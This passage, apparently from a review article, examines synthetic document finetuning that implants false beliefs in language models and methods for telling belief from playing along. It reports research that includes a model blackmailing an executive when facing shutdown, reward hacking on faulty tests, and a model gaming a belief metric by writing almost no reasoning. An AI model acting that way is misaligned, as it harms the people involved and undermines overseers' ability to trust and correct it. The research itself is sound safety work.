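The quality of the arguments matters too. In the published debate about Kansas, the opponent repeatedly objects that a margin of 52% to 48% is too narrow to justify an immediate change in the law. In the part the paper prints, the opponent never cites the real result, in which 59% voted against the amendment. This objection would be no reason for a model that had learned the false result from good sources to abandon it. In a harder test, which used facts about the outside world that contradicted the implanted one, SDF models' answers still supported the implanted fact and often said that the matter required "a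 nuanced understanding". This looks more like lost sensitivity, because a real contradiction should at least have lowered the models' confidence.

Sutradhar and Roger also tested pushback on Qwen3-8B. The user first asks whether the model is sure, then says that authoritative references state the opposite and tells it to correct itself. Models trained with SDF on a single fact kept the false answer more often than models that had the fact only in their prompt. The test used only false facts, so it has the same gap as the debate.

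Documents had a very different effect from arguments. In another experiment by Slocum and colleagues, the edited model appeared to run a web search that returned a detailed account of the true version, and its belief in the implanted fact fell substantially. The researchers then gave the unedited model a search result that supported the false version. For most classes of fact, it moved towards the false version about as much as the edited model had moved towards the true one.

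This comes close to a proper test with control facts. The control is the unedited model's knowledge that cakes bake at 350°F, which is tested against the same kind of document as the implanted 450°F. SDF left the models about as responsive to evidence as they were before. This is encouraging for prompt sensitivity, but if a search result can overturn almost any belief, the test can't distinguish strong beliefs from weak ones. Weaker sources would help. Slocum and colleagues varied how the evidence was presented, and the same account had the least effect in a system prompt, more in a user's statement, and the most in a search result. None of these documents described the fact as having once been true and later changed.

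### What linear probes find

Behaviour can't settle whether a model represents the implanted fact as true, so the researchers also examined its internal vectors. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a vector h from inside the model and estimates the probability that the statement it represents is true:

$$P(\text{true} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

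The experimenter fits w and b to statements whose truth is known, then applies the probe to new statements. Slocum and colleagues trained their probe on 200 statements about ordinary topics, using the vector at the last token in layer 35 of the 70B model. They then gave it pairs of answers about each implanted fact. They counted a pair as implanted belief only if the probe rated the false answer true and the true answer false.

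By this measure, both SDF and prompting succeeded on all but the most egregious facts. But the prompted models had often abandoned the same facts when challenged, so a standard probe classifying a belief as true doesn't show that the belief will last.

A stricter method trains the probe on implanted facts as well. The researchers used the SDF procedure to put 20 false and 20 true facts into one Llama 3.1 8B model, and also tested 20 true facts that needed no training. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each fact. Without the implanted true facts, a probe could identify the false ones by detecting recent training on synthetic text. Slocum and colleagues explain in a summary of the work that if a probe still recognises the false facts, this suggests the model "knows" they are false, even if its answers don't show it.

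The probe detected most of the false facts. It missed the most plausible ones, which were all of those set after the end of the model's training data and three of the five recent events set before it. When the researchers trained the probe without the implanted true facts, it detected more of the recent events, which means that SDF leaves traces of its own, whether or not the implanted fact is false.

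The probe's ability to detect these facts doesn't show that the model disbelieves them. When the researchers broke the probe down into more interpretable parts, some parts responded to false claims, as expected, but others responded to hypothetical scenarios or to how unsurprising a text was. The synthetic documents use words that express surprise far more often than web pages do, so the probe may partly be detecting the writing style of the model that generated them. This experiment also left out the ordinary web pages to save computation, which could have made the traces stronger.

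### Does the belief spread to its neighbours?

*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* uses probes to test whether implanting a fact also changes how a model represents related statements. Its author trained Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on three false facts: the baking instructions, the discovery of a new dwarf planet in 2024, and the claim that arithmetic results depend on where you are. Each fact was tested with 20 statements that would be more likely if it were true, plus their negations. For instance, if astronomers had found a new planet, schools would be more likely to have updated their science curricula.

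The probe's vector w was the average vector for true statements minus the average for false ones. The table gives the probe's average score before training, followed by the change.

| Fact | Statements | 3B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baking | Implanted fact | 0.27, +0.53 | 0.09, +0.38 |
| | Made more likely | 0.48, +0.27 | 0.47, −0.02 |
| | Negations | 0.40, −0.06 | 0.40, −0.05 |
| Planet | Implanted fact | 0.94, +0.05 | 0.85, +0.09 |
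| | Made more likely | 0.82, +0.05 | 0.68, −0.06 |
| | Negations | 0.38, 0.00 | 0.29, −0.03 |
| Arithmetic | Implanted fact | 0.68, +0.21 | 0.40, +0.54 |
| | Made more likely | 0.64, +0.10 | 0.44, +0.16 |
| | Negations | 0.59, −0.22 | 0.54, −0.26 |

In the smaller model, the scores of related statements rose in all three cases, but the scores of some unrelated statements also changed when they should not have. The larger model was more selective, but too much so for the baking fact, whose own score rose from 0.09 to 0.47 while the scores of statements that depend on it hardly changed. This is the familiar gap between direct and indirect questions, here found in the model's internal vectors.

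These scores don't behave like probabilities, so they need careful interpretation. The scores for a statement and its negation should add up to 1, but the 3B model's averages for arithmetic added up to 1.23 before training. For the planet, the 8B model's averages for the statements and their negations both fell after training. The probe also gave the invented planet 0.94 before the 3B model was trained on any text about it, so the probe may measure something closer to plausibility than to belief.

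Training on false facts also narrowed the gap between the average scores of plainly true and plainly false statements. In the 8B model, the gap shrank from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. It stayed at 0.88 or 0.89 after training on travel bookings or ordinary assistant conversations, but fell to 0.75 after training on correct mathematics problems. Much of the effect could therefore come from a change of subject matter rather than from the falsehood of the facts.

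Sutradhar and Roger found related damage with a simpler test. They asked models whether 24 real and 24 fictional things were real, then subtracted the average probability of "real" for the fictional things from the average for the real ones. SDF on a single fact reduced this difference, though scores on three standard exams stayed within noise of the original model's. They don't mention including ordinary web pages in the single-fact training, so the full recipe might do less harm.

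*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports a similar pattern for opinions instead of facts. Training on liberal or conservative conversations changed a model's answers less as the questions grew more distant in meaning from the training text, though the training still affected a task about gender bias.

### Documents that call the fact false

Slocum and colleagues tested whether warnings on the documents would prevent the belief from forming. In one version, a notice at the top of each document said that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In another, the notice also listed which parts were untrue. Both versions reduced belief in the egregious facts but had little or no effect on belief in the others. Yet when the researchers showed the model one of these documents and asked whether it was trustworthy, the model recognized the warning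 and labeled the document false.

*Negation Neglect* (2026) reports a starker case of the same mismatch. Training a model on documents that call a claim false raised its belief in the claim from 2.5% to 88.6%, although the same model rejected the claim when such a document was in its prompt.

Slocum and colleagues suggest that the model may not use its ability to judge documents while it trains, or that it may recognise the falsehood and absorb the claim anyway. The loss function allows either. If a warning replaces the tag g in the formula above, the model can lower its loss by learning that cakes bake at 450°F, or by learning only that documents with this warning contain that claim. Nothing in the training data penalises learning the claim as a general fact, since ordinary web pages seldom mention the baking temperature of a cake.

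If this is right, adding unmarked documents that give the correct temperature should help, because a model that learned the broader lesson would then predict those documents less well. Slocum and colleagues didn't test this prediction, which follows from the formula. The only instruction that stopped the belief across all classes of fact was to pretend that the claim was true, given to the model in training on chat conversations.

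Belief was also about equally strong whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none at all. So a model can distinguish good sources from bad ones in a prompt but ignore the difference when it trains on them. Someone correcting an edit could sensibly put articles debunking the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome into a prompt, but training the model on them might strengthen the claim.

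### A belief that passes the tests and doesn't steer later learning

Ordinary knowledge also affects what a model learns next, and belief-depth tests don't measure this. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) examined this effect using a belief about reward hacking. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the test, for example by ending a program before the checks run. A model that learns to do this in training can start to behave badly in unrelated situations. A prompt that describes the hacking as acceptable during that training prevents the spread. Jose and Stastny asked whether documents could also prevent it if the model was trained on them beforehand.

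They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find weaknesses. The model then passed an adapted set of Slocum and colleagues' tests, including indirect questions, hostile system prompts and debate. They next used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, on 103 coding problems with faulty tests. The documents made behaviour worse. The four models trained on them scored between 0.37 and 0.55, where higher is worse, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for five models trained with neither the documents nor the prompt. The prompt worked as intended.

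Another set of documents did steer later learning. They linked reward hacking with consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results. The model had no strong link between the two before training. Models trained on these documents became more consequentialist as they learned to hack. Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF can add a new association but does not easily override an old one.

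The experiment covers one model and one set of coding problems, and a belief about what is acceptable may not work like a belief about where a building stands. It also used far fewer documents than a model reads in ordinary training, and a larger or better-targeted set might have had more effect. Still, most knowledge edits have to replace an answer the model already has, and that is the kind of edit that went wrong here. A comparable factual test would take a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, train it on new material such as a guide to day trips from the tower that names no city, and check whether it then suggests places near Rome or near Paris.

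## How can a test tell belief from playing along?

A model told to pretend can answer indirect questions correctly without having learned anything new. For example, an unedited model told to pretend that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome can plan a trip there and predict that nearby street signs will be in Italian. The difference between pretending and believing matters most in safety testing, because a model that only plays along with the claim that nobody is testing it may still suspect a test and behave accordingly.

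### A system prompt that scores 100%

A post on the Alignment Forum, *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, describes an attempt to reproduce the first SDF results. Its author wanted to teach Llama 3.3 70B that honey spoils quickly because of its high sugar content, when in fact the sugar helps to preserve it. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 10,000 documents that mentioned the claim, and the author trained the model on them for three passes. The author then applied the four metrics from the original SDF work, with about 50 questions for each:

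- multiple-choice questions that leave out the correct answer
- multiple-choice questions that include it
- open questions about the subject
- questions that present both versions and ask the model to think through which is true

The trained model scored between 48% and 78%, while the original model scored close to 0% on almost everything. Stating the false fact in the system prompt worked poorly on all but the first metric. The author also added ten worked examples to the original model's prompt, with answers that went along with obvious falsehoods, such as the Pacific Ocean being smaller than Lake Superior. With these examples, the original model beat the trained one on all four metrics.

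The author suspected that the examples were working as an instruction to pretend, so tried a system prompt that told the model to pretend the false fact was true. The model scored 100% on every metric. It still scored at or near 100% when the prompt also gave it the true fact or warned it that it had just been finetuned on something false.

One objection is that any test can be deliberately fooled. A pregnancy test is still a good test even though adding hormones to the sample would turn it positive. The author accepts this for models that nobody has told to pretend. But researchers also use these metrics to choose between ways of implanting facts, and a method might score well because the model takes it as a hint to play along. Models sometimes take a flat statement of an implausible fact this way.

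High scores on these four metrics can't rule out that SDF models are pretending, though the result doesn't show that they are. The later tests by Slocum and colleagues are harder, but they mainly compare SDF with system prompts written to convince the model, and those prompts often failed under challenge. A prompt that orders the model to pretend might hold up much better in a debate, which would make it a more demanding baseline.

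### When playing along would hurt someone

The author proposed solving this by asking questions where pretending would conflict with another of the model's goals. Developers train chat models to avoid harming users, so a model might play along with a claim about honey but not with a dangerous one. The new false fact was that bleach is an effective sports drink because its sodium hypochlorite replaces electrolytes lost in sweat. Qwen wrote most or all of the new documents, and the author trained Llama on 10,000 of them as before. The test questions came from imaginary users who clearly meant to drink undiluted bleach. The danger had to be that obvious because Llama would play along if the user mentioned diluting the bleach.

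No version of the model scored high, though the author had expected the trained model to recommend bleach and the prompted models to refuse. The author considered three explanations: that no model could pass such a test, that SDF doesn't instil real beliefs, and that the training was too short. The author favoured the third. The first seems unlikely because Llama readily recommends Gatorade.

A commenter who had run SDF experiments pointed out that the trained model also scored very low on the open questions and those comparing the two versions, so it had hardly learned the claim. The commenter guessed that some of Qwen's documents never stated the claim clearly, or stated it and then called it false. In the commenter's own experiments, consistency had been one of the most important properties of a document set. If this guess is right, we can learn little about harm-based tests from the experiment,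 because it included no model that believed the claim.

The commenter suggested either filtering the documents or using a fact that is harmless alone but dangerous when combined with something else. For example, after a model learns that uranium is lighter than air, a tester could ask whether it is safe to jump off a building on a uranium surfboard. This question would also test indirect recall, since the tester never asks how heavy uranium is.

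Later evidence partially supports the idea. For *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, researchers trained the model on about 20,000 documents saying that Qwen3 believes a certain claim, even though the claim is false. When the system prompt identified the model as Qwen3, it answered as if a harmless claim were true moderately often. It usually did so less often when the prompt identified it as Claude, which suggests that it was playing a role. It adopted harmful claims much less, as expected if concern for the user discourages pretence. The researchers acknowledge that the harmful claims may also have been less plausible.

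An explicit request to role-play can still lead a model to go along with a harmful claim. The model rarely went along with the claim that eating laundry detergent pods is safe, except when the system prompt asked it to role-play Qwen3. The researcher who ran the bleach experiment saw similar behavior in DeepSeek's R1, which continued to give harmful answers inside a scenario that the prompt explicitly marked as fiction.

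A model's failure to act on a fact also doesn't prove that it disbelieves the fact. Apollo Research reports in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* that its models could often recall an implanted fact when asked directly, yet didn't use it in later tasks. The most effective fix was putting prompts from the test at the start of the training documents, but this worked only for some models. If a model trained this way uses the fact in the test, that is weaker evidence that it would use the fact elsewhere.

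### One model for any fact in a tag

Ordinary SDF needs a new training run for each fact or set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger tried to train a single model that would believe any fact placed in a special tag in its system prompt. They call the method prompt-conditioned SDF. The training works like ordinary SDF, except that the tag before each document now contains the fact the document is about.

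A model trained on thousands of different facts can lower its loss on all of them by learning one rule, to write as if the contents of the tag were true. Playing along in this way lowers the loss as much as believing the facts does.

The researchers added two other kinds of training data. Some documents had true facts in the tag, so that the model wouldn't learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. The model also trained on ordinary requests with no tag, an empty tag or a tag containing an irrelevant fact, paired with the original model's answers. Without such examples, models tended to act on false facts even when the tag was absent.

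To separate belief from obedience, Sutradhar and Roger measure a belief rate, which is the share of answers that act on the fact without citing the tag or the system prompt as the source, either in the answer or in the written reasoning. In one experiment, the original Qwen3-8B acted on tagged facts in 30% of its answers, but its belief rate was only 8%.

On simple questions about facts that were not in the training data, the reported belief rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. Most of the gain came from the first 100 facts, and each tenfold increase after that added about 0.1. Adding more facts seems to matter more than adding more documents about each fact. In a smaller experiment with 40 training facts, going from 1 to 500 documents per fact raised the belief rate only from 0.21 to 0.32.

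The same generator wrote the training facts and the held-out ones, which probably made the test easier. On false claims from two public datasets, one of them RippleEdits, the belief rate was about 0.16 after 100 training facts and 0.6 after 4,000, compared with 0.54 and 0.76 on the researchers' own held-out facts. The main results give a higher rate, 0.65, after 100 training facts. The paper doesn't explain why it differs from 0.54, but the 0.65 may include answers that cite the tag.

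The larger Qwen3.6-27B did worse. It acted on about 90% of tagged facts after training on 1,000 or more, but its belief rate never rose above 0.2 because it nearly always cited the prompt. If stronger models are better at tracking where a claim came from, the method may become less useful as models improve.

#### Compared with training on each fact

Sutradhar and Roger also trained 25 ordinary SDF models, each on 10,000 documents about one fact. On questions about causal implications and on Fermi estimates, the prompt-conditioned model used most kinds of fact nearly as often as these models did. The gap was larger on practical tasks, where the prompt-conditioned model cited the prompt far more often, and for events after its original training data ended. The researchers suggest that a model with no earlier knowledge of an event attributes it to the prompt.

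The prompt-conditioned model was also less likely than ordinary SDF models to stand by its implanted fact when challenged. Some challenges were questions that presupposed the true version. For instance, the tag contained the claim that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, and the user asked for the best ferry routes to see the skyline of a city on the Atlantic coast. In other challenges, the user twice told the model that it was wrong. In a separate run of this push-back test, the prompt-conditioned model kept the false fact in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model.

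The new method did less damage than ordinary SDF to the model's ability to tell real things from invented ones. The table gives the average probability of "real" for 24 real things and 24 invented ones, such as the mineral "orrenite".

| Model | Real things | Invented things | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Ordinary SDF, average of 25 models | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
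| Prompt-conditioned SDF | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

Ordinary SDF left the models' confidence in real things intact but made them much more likely to treat nonexistent things as real. The effect was far smaller for well-known fictions such as Hogwarts. A plausible reason is that training on thousands of confident documents about something untrue taught the models that unfamiliar claims are likely to be right. A tester who asks an SDF model about an invented detail could therefore mistake this general credulity for belief in the implanted fact.

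### Why training on a metric weakens it

After this training, the prompt-conditioned model still sometimes cited "the provided facts" in its answers, so Sutradhar and Roger used reinforcement learning to discourage this. An answer to a question about a tagged false fact earned a reward of 1 if it acted on the fact without naming the source, and 0 otherwise. The belief rate rose on held-out questions, and on some tests it matched that of ordinary SDF.

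The trouble is that the reward is almost the same as the metric. Let "silent" mean that an answer uses the fact without citing the tag. How much silence tells us about belief depends on how often a model that is only playing along would also be silent:

$$\frac{P(\text{belief} \mid \text{silent})}{P(\text{playing along} \mid \text{silent})} = \frac{P(\text{silent} \mid \text{belief})}{P(\text{silent} \mid \text{playing along})} \times \frac{P(\text{belief})}{P(\text{playing along})}$$

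Suppose, with invented numbers, that belief and playing along start out equally likely, that a model that believes is silent 95% of the time, and that a model playing along is silent 20% of the time. One silent answer then raises the probability of belief to 83%. If training teaches models that play along to be silent 90% of the time, the same answer raises it only to 51%, so the training raises the score but makes silence almost useless as evidence of belief.

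In early training runs at a higher learning rate, the model reached a perfect belief rate of 1.0 by writing almost no reasoning, so it had nowhere to mention the tag. The researchers later added ordinary requests and rewarded the model for matching the original model's answers to them, partly to prevent this. They acknowledge that even the final version may have learned to stop mentioning the tag without believing any more than before.

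### Looking for "false" inside the model

Because the reward depended only on what the model wrote, Sutradhar and Roger also checked its internal vectors, which the training had not targeted directly. They used the Jacobian lens, a tool introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens translates a vector from the middle of the network into a ranked list of words that the vector makes the model more likely to say, now or later. If h<sub>ℓ,t</sub> is the vector in layer ℓ at token t, the lens first computes

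$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

The matrix J<sub>ℓ</sub> describes how a small change to the vector would alter the final layer at the same token and later ones, averaged over many texts. Multiplying a vector by this matrix and then applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every word. The lens needs no examples labelled true or false, unlike a linear probe.

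The researchers counted how many of the ten highest-ranked words meant "false", such as "wrong", "untrue" or their Chinese equivalents. The table gives the average count in layers 16 to 28 of Qwen3-8B, just after the model processed the tag.

| Model | Fact in the tag | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Ordinary SDF | The false fact it was trained on | 0.006 |
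| Ordinary SDF | A false fact from another model's training | 0.324 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | True | 0.010 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | False | 0.013 |

The prompt-conditioned model showed no more sign of doubt about a false fact than about a true one. The result was the same with a new lens fitted to each trained model, in case training had changed how the vectors encode words.

This is good evidence against one kind of pretence, in which the model represents the claim as false while writing as if it were true, but it may miss other kinds. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 played a character, the lens often showed "disclaimer" and "fictional", and neither word is in the English part of the falsity list. A model that treated the tag as the start of a story might therefore represent the fact as fiction and still score near zero. Running the lens on an original model under the "pretend" prompt would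 show whether the list can detect willing role-play, but the paper reports no such test.

Training also reduced the count where it shouldn't have, on plainly false statements placed in the system prompt without the tag. The original model averaged 1.74 falsity words on these, and the trained models averaged between 0.31 and 0.34. Part of the low count with the tag may therefore reflect a general loss of scepticism. The tool is also limited to concepts that have a single-token name, and it doesn't show how those concepts relate, so "false" might refer to something other than the tagged fact.

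Before reinforcement learning, the count of falsity words had almost no correlation (0.03) with how often the model held on to a fact under push-back. Afterwards the correlation was −0.37, so the model tended to give up more readily on facts that brought up more of these words.

### Train on half the facts, test on the other half

A stricter test comes from research on unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous or private information from a model. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether the information was gone. They finetuned the model on some of the facts it should have lost and measured its accuracy on the others, a method Roger also explains in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*. The facts are independent, so learning some of them can't teach the model the rest. If accuracy on the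 rest rises, the information must still have been in the model, and the finetuning only made the model use it.

Finetuning on a subset of the unlearned facts easily brought back the rest. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) suggests that this happens because unlearning adds one shared mechanism that holds the information back, so removing the mechanism for a few facts removes it for all.

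In a discussion of the first SDF results, Roger proposed a version for implanted facts:

1. Teach a model 100 false facts.
2. Finetune it to tell true facts from false ones, using 50 of the implanted facts.
3. Test it on the other 50.

If the model can pick out the remaining false facts, it must have kept some information that marks them as false. If it can't, even after training that rewards it for trying, pretence is much less likely. With 50 false and 50 true facts in the final test, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%. Roger expected the SDF models of the time to fail.

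Nobody appears to have published this test for implanted facts. The closest is the stricter probe by Slocum and colleagues, which missed only the most plausible false facts. A probe only classifies the model's internal vectors, while Roger's proposal would train the model itself. Finetuning can use information that no linear classifier could find, so the full test might still detect the false facts that the probe missed.

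A model may find the false facts by picking up on traces of the synthetic documents, so this test, like the probe, needs implanted true facts as a control. Slocum and colleagues warn that a capable model that knew about SDF could use any remaining traces to work out which of its beliefs are false. This would be a failure for a safety tester, whatever the model believed before it noticed the traces.

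A score near chance could mean that the finetuning didn't work. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) found that lie detectors finetuned on models' lies generalised poorly to new kinds of cases, where they barely beat prompted detectors. Dividing the facts at random reduces this risk, because both halves then cover similar material. Including false facts that the model is only pretending to believe would also help. If the finetuned model couldn't pick out even those, the test would be too weak to show anything.

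### Is there a belief to find?

The honey experiment's author doubts that language models have crisp beliefs that anyone could check, and describes them as having a collection of belief-like tendencies, as humans do. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) describes attempts to read beliefs from models as "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that researchers don't yet share a framework for the work.

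According to Daniel Dennett, whose work influenced Slocum and colleagues, a system has a belief if attributing that belief to it is a good way to predict what it will do. Sutradhar and Roger use the word in a similar sense, to mean that a model behaves as if it believes. On this view, a model that kept up a pretence in every possible situation would have the belief. Ordinary pretence stops under certain conditions, such as when the game ends or somebody could get hurt. Each behavioural test checks one such condition, and a model can pass one test and fail another. The SDF model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but called it false when reviewing a text, so the question of whether it believes the law has no good yes-or-no answer.

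Others would reply that two models could behave alike in every test while only one represents the fact as false. The lens and the train-on-half test are both meant to detect such a hidden difference. The two sides are closer than they seem, because a hidden representation matters mainly if it could change what the model does in a situation nobody has tested. The developer of a travel assistant can test most of the relevant situations, so it may not matter whether the model "really" believes that the tower is in Rome. It may matter more to a safety tester, who wants to predict behaviour in situations that are too dangerous or rare to stage.

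Sutradhar and Roger ran into this problem when they tried their method in a safety test. A trained Qwen3.6-27B played a company's email assistant that was about to be shut down and could blackmail the executive responsible. It used blackmail in 13 of 120 runs with no added fact, and in 8 of 120 when the tag contained the statement that the situation was real. The model seldom voiced suspicion of a test even without the added fact, so there was little suspicion for the fact to reduce. The researchers don't claim that the model believed the fact, because behaviour alone couldn't show whether it did or was just playing along.

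## How would one build a test of indirect recall and prompt sensitivity?

Behaviour alone may not show whether a model believes an implanted fact, but a good test can rule out simpler explanations of its answers, such as guessing, a memorised string or a badly chosen question. The design below follows one invented fact, though a real study would repeat it with many.

### Choosing the fact

A good subject for the edit is one that models can answer questions about but few texts discuss, such as the International Olive Council, an intergovernmental body with its headquarters in Madrid. The invented fact is that the Council moved its headquarters to Tunis in March 2019. Because this fact describes a move and gives its date, questions about earlier years have a clear answer. The Eiffel Tower would be a poor choice because its location is so well known that it would be hard to edit, and recent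 models were probably trained on papers that put the tower in Rome.

*FICTIONALQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) uses only invented material. The researchers had GPT-4o make up 100 events, write 15 documents about each in styles such as news articles and blog posts, and write 7,500 questions about the documents. GPT-4o then tried to answer every question twice, once without the source document ("blind") and once with it in the prompt. After the researchers removed duplicates and the questions that GPT-4o could answer blind, 3,036 questions remained.

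If both the subject and the event are invented, the fact is very unlikely to be in the model's training data. But such a fact replaces no old answer, so it can't test reversion. The move to Tunis is also absent from the training data, but it replaces an old answer, "Madrid", so it can test reversion.

The edit should move the Council to a real city, because even a good edit would probably fail the chained questions if the city were invented. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) finetuned models on facts about invented characters, such as whom Russ married and where Russ's spouse was born. The models recalled the separate facts but did no better than chance when they had to combine two of them without writing out their reasoning. They often succeeded when one fact was new and the other came from ordinary training.

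### The questions

| Type | Question | Right answer after the edit | Answer before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | In which city does the International Olive Council have its headquarters? | Tunis | Madrid |
| Paraphrased | Where would I find the International Olive Council's head office? | Tunis | Madrid |
| Alias | Where is the International Olive Oil Council (its former name) based? | Tunis | Madrid |
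| Reversed | Which intergovernmental commodity body has its headquarters in Tunis? | The Council | Varies |
| Two-hop, edited fact first | What is the most successful football club in the city where the Council is based? | Espérance de Tunis | Real Madrid |
| Two-hop, edited fact second | In which city is the publisher of the journal *Olivae* based? | Tunis | Madrid |
| Practical task | I have a meeting at the Council's head office next week. Plan my trip from Berlin. | A trip to Tunis | A trip to Madrid |
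| Negated | Name a city where the Council does not have its headquarters. | Any city but Tunis | Any city but Madrid |
| Other fact | Which food does the Council set standards for? | Olive oil | Olive oil |
| Earlier date | Where did the Council have its headquarters in 2015? | Madrid | Madrid |

The last three detect a model that outputs "Tunis" whenever the Council's name appears. Unedited models also handle "not" badly, so the negated question should also be scored before the edit.

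To test prompt sensitivity, the tester puts different passages before the direct question. The passages should be the same length but support different conclusions.

| Passage | Proper effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| A history of Venetian glass | None |
| A description of Madrid's metro | None |
| An embassy notice with the Council's address in Tunis | More confidence in "Tunis" |
| An undated travel blog that mentions the Council's Madrid office | Slightly less confidence in "Tunis" |
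| An undated encyclopedia entry that gives Athens | Less confidence in "Tunis", with any shift going to "Athens" |
| A press release from the Council, dated last month, on its move from Tunis to Athens | "Athens" for today, "Tunis" for 2020 |
| A chapter of a novel in which the Council meets permanently on a ship | "A ship" for the novel, "Tunis" for the real world |

The press release supplies the test that seems to be missing from published work.

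### Comparisons

A score for the edited model means little alone. Five comparisons help to explain it.

- The unedited model answers the same questions. If it already names Espérance, perhaps because Tunisia produces a lot of olive oil, the question doesn't depend on the edit.
- The unedited model answers with the new fact in its prompt. If it still gets a question wrong, the question may be unclear or too hard, and the edited model's failure on it says little about the edit.
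- The unedited model answers after an instruction to pretend that the fact is true. A high score from the edited model is evidence of more than playing along only if it differs from this model somewhere.
- The unedited model answers matching questions about control facts. The European Medicines Agency makes a good control because it really did move, from London to Amsterdam, in 2019. Ajax takes the place of Espérance, and the press release announces a move from Amsterdam.
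- A model with a sham edit answers the questions about the Council. The tester makes this edit by the same method, but with an invented fact about a different organisation.

The results of Kirchenbauer and colleagues show why the sham edit matters. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on documents covering two thirds of their events, then gave it multiple-choice questions about all of them. Accuracy rose from 31.9% to 45.3% on events in the training documents and almost as much, from 30.5% to 43.4%, on events the model had never read about. They conclude that the model mostly learned general features of the fictional documents rather than particular facts.

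Poor answer options explain part of this. One odd option, "Western and Eastern", appeared in nearly a third of the questions. The model had initially preferred that option in 26% of the questions about trained events that it learned to answer. A model can stop choosing an absurd answer without learning the right one. Open-ended questions avoid this problem, but one would still need a sham edit to show whether training on documents about relocated organisations makes a model more likely to say that any organisation has moved.

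### Separating recall from use

Each indirect question also needs a matching direct question. *Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses such pairs to test assistants that keep searchable notes about a user. Its benchmark, InMind, has 125 tasks. In one, a user mentions a tree-nut allergy and, many conversations later, asks for a macaron recipe. Macarons normally contain almond flour, so the assistant should warn the user.

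If it doesn't, there are three possible reasons to check. A direct question about the allergy checks whether the system stored the note. Putting the note in the prompt checks whether the model has information about what macarons contain. To check whether the search found the note, a judge reads the text that the search returned, without seeing the assistant's answer.

With the note in its prompt, the model handled 84.0% of the indirect requests correctly. When systems had to find the note themselves, the best one handled 16.0%, although some answered nearly all the direct questions. The search returned the right note for at most 12.0% of the indirect requests, so most failures happened before the model could use the fact.

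These figures concern external stores and don't predict how weight edits will perform. The same method works for weight edits, except that there are no search results to read. The tester can instead ask the model to state where the Council is based before it answers the football question. If this changes the answer from "Real Madrid" to "Espérance", the model had the fact but didn't use it until it was asked to state it. If the model writes "Tunis" and then "Real Madrid", it recalled the fact but still didn't use it.

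Li and colleagues note that their benchmark gives credit for warnings but has no tasks where a warning would be out of place. In the Council test, the negated question and the question about another fact serve as such tasks.

### Does the model know the other links?

The football question also requires the model to recall that Espérance is the most successful club in Tunis, and one correct answer isn't enough to show that it does so reliably. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) accept a chained question only if the model passes two checks. It must give consistent, correct answers about every link in several wordings, and it must answer each step correctly on its own. When they used only the second check, 15% to 44% of the accepted cases depended on facts that the model didn't reliably recall.

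For the Council, the tester would ask about football in Tunis in at least four wordings and drop the chained question if the model missed any of them. Repeating this check after the edit would show whether the edit damaged the link. For the *Olivae* question, the tester would check that the model knows who publishes the journal.

Even if the model knows the intermediate fact, a question is unsuitable if the model can answer it without using that fact. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, leave out questions whose first subject and final answer may have appeared together in training text. By this standard, the dialling code for the Medicines Agency would make a bad control question. Contact pages print the Agency's name beside a Dutch telephone number, so a model could answer without retrieving "Amsterdam".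 A question whose answer is Ajax would be better, because few pages mention both the club and the Agency.

Even after all these checks, models differ in how well they combine facts they know. Three of the models that Yu and colleagues tested were about equally reliable on single facts, but they failed 0%, 12% and 47% of the questions that needed two facts. Each figure comes from only 17 to 25 questions, so the exact values are uncertain, but the gap between the lowest and highest is large enough that a study of edits has to measure this ability separately, using the control facts.

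### A score for indirect recall

Let E be the share of indirect questions that the edited model answers correctly, and U the share on which the unedited model gives the same new answers. Let C be the share of matching questions about control facts that the unedited model answers correctly. Then

$$\text{Indirect recall} = \frac{E-U}{C-U}$$

A score of 0 means the edit added nothing, and 1 means the model uses the implanted fact as well as it uses ordinary facts. A negative score means the model gives the new answers less often than before the edit.

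As an invented example, if E is 0.40, U is 0.05 and C is 0.85, the score is 0.35/0.80, or 0.44. If the edited model also answers 95% of direct questions correctly, the edit looks nearly perfect on the standard test, but the edited fact is less than half as useful as an ordinary one. If the unedited model answers 80% of the indirect questions correctly with the fact in its prompt, the same formula gives 0.94, so most of the shortfall comes from how the edit stored the fact.

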